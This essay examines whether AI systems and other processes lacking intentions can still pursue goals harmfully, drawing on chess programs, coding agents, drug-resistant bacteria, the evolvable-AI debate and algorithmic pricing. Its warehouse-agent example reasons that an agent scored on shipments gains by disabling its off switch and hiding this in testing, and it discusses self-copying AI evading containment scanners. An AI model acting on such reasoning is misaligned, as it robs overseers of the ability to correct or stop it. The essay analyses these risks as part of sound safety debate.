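Garry Kasparov had a similar surprise in a real match in February 1996, when the computer Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces his account. He had thought a computer would never make such a move, because it could not see the long-term consequences of changes in the pawn structure. Deep Blue's rule for scoring a position was fairly simple, but it searched so many moves ahead that those consequences affected its choice anyway. It won that game, and in 1997 it won a match against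 him. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that losing all passion for chess would cripple a rising human player, but Deep Blue never had any passion and did not need it.

Deep Blue's builders did have intentions. They wanted to beat Kasparov, and they also wanted scientific fame and promotion within IBM, according to *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It. But they did not select the pawn move. A defender of the bridging premise can trace the program's general aim back to the builders, who did not have to foresee or intend the particular means.

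*Machine wanting* (2013) takes the opposite view of such machines. It argues that a want is a physical thing or event, not a proposition, so pure logic cannot produce one. It concludes that a pure-logic machine will never want anything, and that its behaviour will never be goal-directed in the way that deliberate human behaviour is. The claim about logic may well be right, but a chess program does not have to derive its goal by logic. Its programmers supply the scoring rule, which physically affects the machine's choice of move when the program runs, and that is enough for a functional goal.

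### What happens when the signal fails

Chess is an easy case, because the program has an exact record of the board and the rules define success. Elsewhere, a system has to rely on signals that may be wrong. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a thermostat that turns the heating on below 70°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67, the heating stays on, and nothing in the device detects that the reading should have risen. In Saba's terms, the thermostat cannot tell that it has achieved its goal, and this missing knowledge causes the house to overheat.

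Saba also worries that a system might get stuck on its first subgoal, and some animals do. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 on a digger wasp that drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to pull the cricket in. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and Fabre repeated this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

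The wasp that got stuck could still provision her nest when no one interfered. Her routine relied on a signal that was accurate under normal conditions, and the routine failed when Fabre changed those conditions. Saba is right that a plan with several stages needs some way to register progress. The plan will work in a wider range of conditions if the signal is better and the system can do more when the signal is wrong. Neither improvement requires a general ability to tell truth from falsehood, and nor does registering progress in the first place.

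### Coding agents and their tests

Saba described language models as passive, and a chatbot that only writes text fits that description fairly well. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run programs. It typically works in a loop:

1. The model proposes a change to the code.
2. The software makes the change and runs a set of tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do.
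3. The software returns the results to the model as text.
4. If a test fails, the model proposes another change. If they all pass, it goes on to the next part of the task.

Suppose the task is to add a 10 per cent discount to an online shop. The model's first attempt subtracts 10 dollars by mistake. A test checks a 40-dollar item, which should cost 36 dollars, and reports that the code gave 30. The model then replaces the subtraction with multiplication by 0.9, and the test passes. The computer ran the code and compared two numbers, so the model did not have to work out from its training text whether the first version was correct.

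By 2026, such agents often completed tasks with several dependent stages, which they would hardly ever do if Saba's repaired argument were sound. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) tests longer projects and reports that AI systems can rebuild entire programs without the original source code.

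METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the same ability differently. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that year, and about five hours for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. The test contains few very long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. More capable models have come out since, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that progress was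 becoming harder to measure.

The programmer Jason Gorman doubts that agents can work reliably for long without supervision. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026), he writes that when people leave agents to run for hours or days, the code is often broken and nobody notices. He bases this partly on mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately put faults into code to see whether the tests catch them. In the discount example, if the only test uses a 100-dollar item, subtracting 10 dollars and taking off 10 per cent both give 90, so the faulty version passes and the agent moves on.

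Gorman's criticism gives good reason not to trust an agent's work unchecked, but little reason to worry less about harm. When its signal is wrong, the agent still carries on with the plan, and the faulty code may end up in a hospital or a bank.

Saba's emphasis on checking does help explain where agents are weak. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models have improved most in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The pattern is less clear within software work, where OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run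 checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on machines that "want"

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. In the *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that such an AI "will behave as though it wants things", meaning that it will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It may or may not have feelings or desires like a person's. Because the claim is about goal-directed behaviour, someone who accepts that machines have no genuine intentions can accept it too.

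Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training would produce such behaviour by comparing two drivers. One memorises the turns for each journey, while the other learns the street map and works out routes. In a town with 20 destinations, there are 20 × 19 = 380 journeys from one to another. The first driver needs a separate list of turns for each journey, and a closed road makes some of the lists useless. The second needs one map and a way of searching it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same advantage is why natural selection, which has no foresight, produced animals that predict and plan. They expect training to favour planning in AI systems for the same reason.

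The advantage comes in degrees, as they acknowledge, and a little planning can help long before a system can plan everything. Their argument therefore makes it likely that capable systems will steer towards outcomes in some respects. How far ahead those systems will look and which outcomes they will steer towards are separate questions.

### Lance Fortnow's objection

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reviewed the book in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which reads and writes symbols according to fixed, simple instructions. He writes that such a machine has no wants or desires and that "all it does is follow its instructions". In his view, an AI's apparent pursuit of goals is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. He worries more about people who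 misuse AI or trust it too much.

Deep Blue also only followed its instructions. Kasparov had said in 1989 that a machine would always remain a machine, a tool to help the player prepare, and that none would ever beat him. Deep Blue was still a machine when it beat him. To know whether a machine will do harm, we need to know what its instructions lead it to do, not just that it follows them.

Fortnow himself explains why this is hard to find out, citing Rice's theorem. The theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the answer 7 for at least one input. For any such property, no general procedure can correctly tell from the code of every program whether the program has it. So we cannot in general tell from the code what a program will do, even though the program only follows that code.

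The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs and learn more by testing them, so it does not show that AI is dangerous. Language models also present a practical difficulty, as Saba describes, because whatever a model has learned lies in billions of numerical weights, none of which means anything on its own.

Fortnow draws a different lesson from the theorem, that we should not mistake complexity for agency. He is right, since a program can be baffling without having a goal. But an observer can test whether a program is goal-directed, without reading its code, by putting obstacles in its way. One commenter suggested that Dennett's intentional stance may now describe language models better than the design stance people take towards most programs. Fortnow objects that treating computers as agents "substitutes metaphor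 for mechanism". But in the chess example, the search and the scoring rule are the mechanism, and "the program is trying to checkmate" is a short description of what they do.

### Do long tasks bring wants with them?

MIRI claims that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, which is a stronger claim than that planning is useful. Events keep disrupting plans, so a system that completes long tasks needs the skill to get round obstacles and a disposition to keep going. It could not simply write out a complete plan in advance. For a project with 10 stages that can each turn out in 5 ways, such a plan would have to cover 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of events. It is far easier to look at what has happened and work out the next step. MIRI cites the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans at once when an opponent interferes but never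 stops playing to win.

A sceptic can reply that a system may be very good at working out how to achieve a goal without being committed to that goal. The same system can answer "what would maximise X?" and "what would maximise Y?" equally well. A locksmith can explain how a burglar would get into a house without wanting to burgle it. A chess program will find the best move for White and then, if asked, the best move for Black.

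This is a good reply about the answering system alone, but it is less reassuring once someone connects the system to a loop that carries out each answer, reports the result and asks again. The loop as a whole steers towards X, even if the answering system would work just as readily towards Y. Coding agents have this structure. When a test fails, the agent looks for another way to make it pass, which is the persistence that MIRI describes.

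The sceptic's distinction still matters for control, because a person who can change the question can change what the loop pursues. Whether the loop would interfere with that person depends on what its score covers. Stockfish plays chess relentlessly, but it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. The positions it searches contain only chess pieces, so no move it considers could protect its power supply.

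An invented warehouse agent shows what a wider score could do. Its score is the number of orders it ships in a month, and it can predict the effects of its actions on its own operation. It expects to ship 1,000 orders if nobody interferes. There is a 20 per cent chance that a manager will switch it off halfway through, after 500 orders. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected number is

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900.

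If the agent can disable the switch without losing anything, the expected number is 1,000, so disabling the switch ranks higher. Now suppose its score depends only on whether it packs the next order correctly. Disabling the switch doesn't improve that score, so it ranks no higher than leaving the switch alone.

Both versions could work in the warehouse for a month, so the length of a task does not by itself determine how much a system will protect its goal. Developers might train an agent for a six-month project by having people rate how promising each hour's work looks, rather than by scoring the final result. Such an agent would have less to gain from tampering with the switch, though it might learn to produce work that only looks promising. It might also do the job less well, and if it did much worse, companies would be tempted to score final results instead.

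The figures from 2026 show agents completing tasks that would take a person hours or longer, which requires recovering from at least some setbacks. They cannot settle the disagreement between MIRI and the sceptic, because they do not measure whether an agent keeps an aim from one task to the next, or whether it would protect that aim from the people who set it.

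## Drug-resistant bacteria and the interests that evolution creates

Chess programs and coding agents have builders who wanted them to reach some goal, so a defender of the bridging premise can try to trace any harm back to a human intention. That is much harder with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Nobody designed them to survive the drugs, the doctors who prescribe the drugs want the opposite, and a bacterium has no brain, so it cannot intend anything. Resistance still spreads and kills people. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only deaths that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. It estimated that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths that year.

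### How resistance arises

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and dividing in two. Occasionally a copying error, or mutation, happens to protect the cell from a drug, for instance by changing the protein that the drug targets. Such mutations arise whether or not the cell needs them. Joshua and Esther Lederberg demonstrated this in 1952 by pressing velvet onto a dish of bacteria and using it to stamp copies, in the same arrangement, onto dishes that contained streptomycin. Resistant colonies grew at the same spots on each copy. The Lederbergs then isolated resistant bacteria from the matching spots on the original dish, where they had never been exposed to the drug.

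An invented example shows how quickly a few such cells can take over. Suppose an infection grows from one cell to a billion, and a mutation that gives resistance occurs once in 100 million divisions. Producing a billion cells takes about a billion divisions, so the mutation occurs about

10⁹ ÷ 10⁸ = 10

times. If we ignore any offspring that the mutants already have, about 10 resistant cells exist before the patient takes the first dose. The drug kills all the others. The survivors grow back to a billion after *n* doublings, where

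10 × 2ⁿ = 10⁹, so *n* = log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6.

That is 27 doublings, which take less than 14 hours if the cells divide every half hour. The new population is entirely resistant, so the same drug no longer works. In a real patient, the immune system often kills the last few bacteria, which is one reason a single drug usually cures an infection.

Suppose the doctor gives two drugs together, and resistance to each requires a separate mutation at the same rate. The chance of both mutations in one division is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶. Over a billion divisions we should expect 10⁻⁷ doubly resistant cells, or one in every ten million such infections. A cell can also acquire the mutations one after the other, which makes double resistance somewhat more likely but still very rare. If the doctor instead gives the same two drugs in turn, the treatment fails, because the ten cells that survive the first drug grow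 back to a billion, and about ten of that billion will also resist the second.

Doctors have treated tuberculosis with several drugs at once since the 1950s for this reason. The method depends on the mutations being independent, and it can break down when bacteria pick up a loop of DNA that carries resistance to several drugs together. Another approach is to use less of the drug. According to *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, many people in agriculture now believe that chemicals stay effective for longer if farmers use them to contain a pest rather than eradicate it, because the susceptible survivors compete with the resistant ones. The same paper finds that containment could help some patients but would fail sooner than standard treatment in other cases. To choose between these strategies, a doctor needs to know about the bacteria's mutation and growth rates, not their motives.

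### The giant plate

Michael Baym and colleagues filmed the process for *Spatiotemporal Microbial Evolution on Antibiotic Landscapes* (2016), using a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes a base of firm black jelly, divided into zones of increasing antibiotic concentration, under a layer of softer jelly that lets the bacteria swim. The bacteria start in a zone without the drug. Once they have used up the nutrients there, only mutants that can survive in the next zone can reach its food.

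In the best-known run, the researchers placed the gut bacterium *E. coli* at both ends of the dish and used the antibiotic trimethoprim. The outermost drug zones held a little more trimethoprim than the bacteria could tolerate. Each zone further in was ten times stronger, so the middle of the dish held a thousand times as much as the first drug zone. The bacteria spread to the first border and stopped there until a mutant got across. Its descendants fanned out until they met the next border. The bacteria reached the middle in about eleven days.

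*Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment with another drug. The concentration began at 4.8 micrograms per millilitre, twice the amount that stops the original strain, and rose fivefold at each step to 600. The bacteria reached the strongest zone within nine days. Samples from the plate withstood more than 1,000 micrograms per millilitre, over 400 times the original strain's limit.

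*Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which used a smaller version of these plates, lists among its limitations that it tested a single laboratory strain and did not capture genes that pass between bacteria. Such transfers do much to spread resistance among hospital patients, so the plates probably give too narrow a picture of how bacteria become resistant.

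Even so, the films refute one version of the bridging premise, which holds that a process without intentions can do damage, as a flood does, but cannot get past obstacles that people put in its way. The bacteria got past every border on the plate, although researchers had chosen each one because it would stop the bacteria that came before.

### What selection cannot do

Nothing on the plate works quite like the dial on a thermostat. No cell stores a target level of resistance, and nothing measures how far the population has to go. Only the cells that can live in the next zone reproduce there, and this difference in reproduction serves as both a goal and a sensor.

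Selection also cannot look ahead. A chess program can give up its queen because it has already examined the position two moves later, but selection does not preserve a costly change for the sake of a later benefit. Baym and colleagues found that the most resistant mutants did not always lead the advance. Some were trapped behind less resistant bacteria that had reached the fresh food first, whereas someone planning to cross the plate would have brought the hardier cells forward. Treatment with two drugs exploits the same weakness. While both drugs are present, a mutation that protects against only one of them gives a cell no advantage, so it does not spread before a mutation that protects against the other appears.

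Drug-resistant bacteria are an imperfect comparison for AI. A system that predicts the results of its actions can find solutions that natural selection would miss, but a single AI system lacks the enormous numbers and rapid reproduction that let bacteria succeed.

Evolution is also easy to confuse with the organisms it produces. An individual *E. coli* has something like a functional goal. As it swims, it compares the nutrients around it with those of a few seconds ago, and it changes direction less often when nutrient levels are rising. This is feedback like a thermostat's, inside one cell. Resistance, however, is a change in the make-up of a population, and it came about because the cells without the mutation died, not because any cell tried to become resistant.

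In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists are entitled to talk of goals. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent that aims to survive and reproduce from treating natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants. He defends the first only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal instead of working against one another. Organisms usually meet this condition, but some male fruit flies carry a gene that destroys the sperm that lack it. The gene spreads while the fly's fertility falls, and to that extent the fly does not behave like a single agent.

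Okasha is more doubtful about Mother Nature, because selection does not reliably push a population towards any fixed end. Trees in a forest grow tall because they shade one another. Each tree uses resources to grow a long trunk, but the forest as a whole gets no more light than if they had all stayed short.

By Okasha's test of unity of purpose, we can call a bacterium an agent with some justification, but not the spread of resistance through a hospital. Yet the spread makes the drugs useless, so unity of purpose matters much less for whether something is dangerous than for whether the word "agent" fits. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea points out that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to give them consistency and unity of purpose, by design or by training, and that most accounts of AI agency have overlooked this. A chatbot that helps one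 customer write a burglary scene and another choose a burglar alarm has no obvious single purpose of its own.

### Interests in place of intentions

A defender of the dismissal can accept all this and still argue that bacteria, though they have no intentions, may have something that AI systems lack because they are products of natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls it an interest. In *What Does AI Want?*, he explains that genes have interests because of a feedback loop in which a gene's effects influence how common it will be in later generations. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the markings have something at stake. Boudry argues that a language model in use has no such stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives the person it is talking to.

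This is a better argument than Boden's appeal to needs and feelings, since it doesn't depend on bacteria feeling anything. It also removes the counterexample, because if harmful pursuit requires interests rather than intentions, resistant bacteria meet the requirement and AI systems might not.

Boudry developed the position with Simon Friederich, another philosopher, in answer to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies would subject AI systems to natural selection. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, set out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks said that AI systems will meet all three, and that since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, we should expect selfish AI.

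Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions. Breeders killed dogs that bit people, or stopped them from breeding, and over many generations this produced meek, obedient animals. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich think the resulting traits depend heavily on this. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral or wild if the animals choose their own mates. House cats fall in between, because most of them still choose their own.

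By this standard, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decided what to build, release and withdraw; GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition does not have to change this, because customers and regulators can select for safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they believe are dangerous.

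Boudry and Friederich anticipate the objection that a clever system might notice what its breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. They answer that such a system would need a selfish motive to begin with, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This answer is right if the motive has to be an evolved drive to survive, but it is less convincing if any functional goal is enough. The invented warehouse agent gained by disabling its off switch because it shipped more orders that way, and an agent scored the same way could gain by hiding this during a test. They set arguments of this kind aside as outside the scope of their paper, and Boudry has since called them weak and speculative.

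They point out that some people breed dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would be domesticated in the strict sense, because people would control every step of their reproduction, but "domesticated", they write, "should not be equated with 'safe.'" They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

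Boudry and Friederich claim that two particular traits, selfishness and a drive to dominate, are unlikely to appear unless someone selects for them or selection is blind. That is a substantial reason to doubt some stories about AI takeover, but it is not a defense of the bridging premise, even in a version about interests. Whether a domesticated system does harm still depends on what its breeders want and how well they can tell what they have bred.

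### Purposes that come from outside

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached similar conclusions independently. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he writes that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about what intelligence must be like. Boudry quotes two of his main points. The first is that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and whole systems do not struggle to survive. The second is that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one brief task and then stop, so there is no lasting entity that could have a drive to survive.

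The point about brief tasks is a good reason to doubt that a machine would scheme for years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model could cause harm within a single task, or that many short tasks could add up to harm. A goal can also outlast the copy of the model that is pursuing it. A company can store an objective and a list of unfinished work in a file, then start a new copy of the model each morning to continue the work.

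Shea's version is the most careful, and it grants AI systems more. His *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, from November 2026, summarises a new paper in the journal *Mind & Language*. He accepts that AI agents have purposes and are not merely links in a chain of causes, like rocks and glaciers. But in his view people impose those purposes from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He denies that this distinction is a prejudice in favour of flesh and blood. He says machines could acquire purposes of their own and sees tiny hints of this already, but he thinks we can still choose to keep building tools instead.

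In the same summary Shea writes that current AI systems lack purposes of their own "even when they start pursuing non-aligned goals". A system can therefore pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want and still have only imposed purposes. His distinction may matter a great deal for whether we owe anything to AI systems, which is one of the reasons he gives for drawing it. He does not use it to argue that these systems are harmless, and it does not show that they are.

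### The argument over evolvable AI

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people staying in control of reproduction. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that this control may not last. They call AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution "evolvable AI". In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they list developments that move AI toward such evolution, such as evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves. They recommend controlling replication and selecting against deception.

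The PNAS paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it. The distinction is close to that between domestic and feral animals. Blind selection among programs is possible. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry retells the paper's example of Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared, and then parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran in a closed environment, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

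Müller and his co-authors also draw the comparison with antibiotics. Imperfect containment of something that evolves favours variants that can evade it. If a scanner finds and deletes 99 of every 100 copies of a self-copying program, the hundredth may have escaped by luck, in which case its copies will be as easy to find as before. But if it escaped because of a heritable difference in its code, its copies will share that difference, and the scanner will soon catch very little. As with the bacteria, this can happen without any copy wanting to escape.

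Boudry accepts this for AI that has gone feral, and thinks some AI is bound to do so eventually. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, that neither side finally wins. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, which is some reassurance about extinction but doesn't rule out a great deal of damage. Antibiotic resistance, for example, has not ended civilisation, but it contributes to millions of deaths a year.

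The disagreement is sharper over breeding under human control. The PNAS paper says that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour, which had no effect on whether people could control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program considers only chess moves, so coding agents would be a better test.

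In their published answer, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, because they cannot read its inner workings. Rare catastrophic failures may then escape them. Some invented figures make the difficulty plain. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses and its developers test it on 10,000 typical cases, the chance that they see even one failure is

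1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. If customers then use it 100 million times, they should expect about 100 disasters.

Boudry concedes that this is "not without risk", but observes that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. In an earlier paper, he and Friederich mention that potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. Traditional breeders could usually limit such mistakes because a new variety spreads slowly, whereas a software company can give a new model to all its customers on the same day.

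Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They are right not to call this evolution. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, since the copies must also differ in ways that affect their success and that later copies inherit. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter to the same journal, calls the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Until then, both sides can classify the same system differently.

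### A market that bred bad arithmetic

Most of this debate has gone on without experiments. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, supplied one in October. They set up populations of 20 agents, all running on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave them multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. The experiment worked as follows:

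1. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong.
2. It pays 1 unit for each token it writes, a token being a word or part of a word.
3. An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the population.
4. The language model rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, with instructions only to vary it, and a new agent starts with the result.

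Nobody told the agents about the payments or the bankruptcies. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not form a strategy. At the start they wrote an average of 309 tokens per problem, a level at which an agent loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. After 25 rounds the average was 160 tokens, a level at which an agent loses 60 units a round and survives until the seventeenth.

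Accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10 per cent over the same period. Payment did not depend on accuracy, but models get more sums right when they write out their working, so selection for short answers also made wrong answers more common. By the end, the prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

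Two comparisons make it likely that selection caused the collapse. When the researchers fined agents for wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When they removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which could have been chance. Random rewriting of the prompts therefore does not explain the collapse.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because they knew that longer working goes with better arithmetic. In that sense they foresaw the result, but their foresight played no part in the mechanism that produced it. A firm that dropped its most expensive agents every month and copied the cheap ones could get the same result without foreseeing it. This would be most likely where nobody checks the answers, since customers who check would soon stop paying for a service that is wrong nine times out of ten.

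This was breeding by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because people set the rules of reproduction. The result supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding can go wrong, at least in a simple laboratory case with one model and one kind of problem. It does not support Hendrycks's prediction of selfish machines, because the agents became terse and unreliable, but nothing suggests that they sought power.

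### Whether a borrowed purpose does less harm

In Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* (1874), a young sheepdog chases a farmer's flock through a hedge and over the edge of a chalk pit. Two hundred ewes die and the farmer is ruined. Hardy explains that the dog thought he was kept for running after sheep, so the more he ran after them the better. The dog gains nothing from the chase and is shot the same day. He has a mind and some interests of his own, but the disaster comes from the purpose people bred and trained him for, which he pursues without knowing where to stop.

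The ewes suffer the same harm whether or not the purpose was borrowed. The same holds for a system that has no mind at all. The crew chose the torpedo's target, but the torpedo strikes just as hard as it would if it had chosen the target itself. Boudry concedes something similar about evolved things when he writes that a virus may not "want" to kill you but "can still wreak plenty of havoc along the way".

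The origin of a system's purpose affects which harms are likely. An evolved organism protects itself in almost every situation because its ancestors survived and reproduced by doing so. A system that people built for one job may do nothing between tasks and make no effort to survive. If Boudry, Drexler and Shea are right about current AI, we have less reason to fear a general struggle for survival between machines and people, but about as much reason as before to fear a system that does its job destructively or a job that someone defined badly.

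An imposed purpose is also safer in one respect, because whoever imposed it can usually change it. Nobody can do this for a resistant infection. Boudry relies on this advantage when he notes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deceptive behaviour makes a model less likely to have successors. Such correction works well if the early failures are small and people notice them, but Hardy's farmer discovered his dog's fault only after it had driven his sheep into the pit.

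## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

In a market, thousands of people act for their own reasons, and the result is often something that none of them chose. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a merchant who thinks only of his own gain is "led by an invisible hand" to promote an end he never intended. Friedrich Hayek gave an example in 1945. If a source of tin runs out, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though few of them know why it is scarce and nobody has told them to save it.

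Smith and Hayek mostly had beneficial results in mind, but a market can also leave people worse off without anyone intending it. Prices make a good test case because economists can measure the harm by comparing what customers pay with what they would pay if firms competed.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and a separate program sets each firm's price. Each unit costs 1 to make. A product's appeal, *w*, falls as its price, *p*, rises:

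*w* = exp(8 − 4*p*).

Out of every 100 customers, the number who buy from the first firm is

*q*₁ = 100 × *w*₁ ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1),

where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The firm's profit is (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁.

At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both firms would choose. Some pairs of programs ended up charging the same steady price, most often 1.78. The formulas give these results per 100 customers:

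| Price at both firms | Profit of each firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.29 | 6 |
| 1.78 (most common shared price) | 32.30 | 17 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 27 |

At 1.78, customers who still buy pay 0.31 more than they would under competition, and about 11 more in every 100 go without.

Such a price is hard to maintain, because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. If one firm drops from 1.78 to 1.61, its profit for that round rises to 35.5 and its rival's falls to 23.0. The rival then has the same reason to undercut. In a single round, standard theory predicts that both firms will charge 1.47.

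### How the programs learned

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and with 15 choices in each, a table of 3,375 entries. An entry estimates how much profit the firm will earn, now and later, if it charges a certain price in a certain situation. A round works as follows:

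1. The program finds the row of its table for the previous round's prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest entry in that row or, some of the time, a price at random.
3. Customers buy, and the program receives its own firm's profit.
4. It corrects the entry it has just used.

The correction follows the rule

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)].

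Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the program charged, *π* is the profit it earned, and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The last term is the highest entry in the row for *s*′, over all 15 prices *b*. In the main experiment, the learning rate, *α*, was 0.15 and the discount factor, *δ*, was 0.95. The new entry is therefore 85 per cent of the old one plus 15 per cent of a fresh estimate, which is the profit just earned plus 95 per cent of the highest entry in the row for *s*′.

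Suppose the entry for charging 1.78 after both firms charged 1.78 is 600. The firm earns 32.3, and the best entry in the next row is 620. The new entry is

0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32.3 + 0.95 × 620) = 603.2.

A price that earns little in one round can gain value in this way because of the profit it leads to later. The program accounts for this future profit without modeling its rival or predicting what the rival will do.

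At first the programs chose prices almost entirely at random. The share of random choices then fell steadily, to 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and they ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters. The programs could not communicate, and their design included no instruction to cooperate or to take the rival's profit into account.

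To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain,

*Δ* = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. Two firms that both charge 1.78 have a profit gain of

(32.30 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.87.

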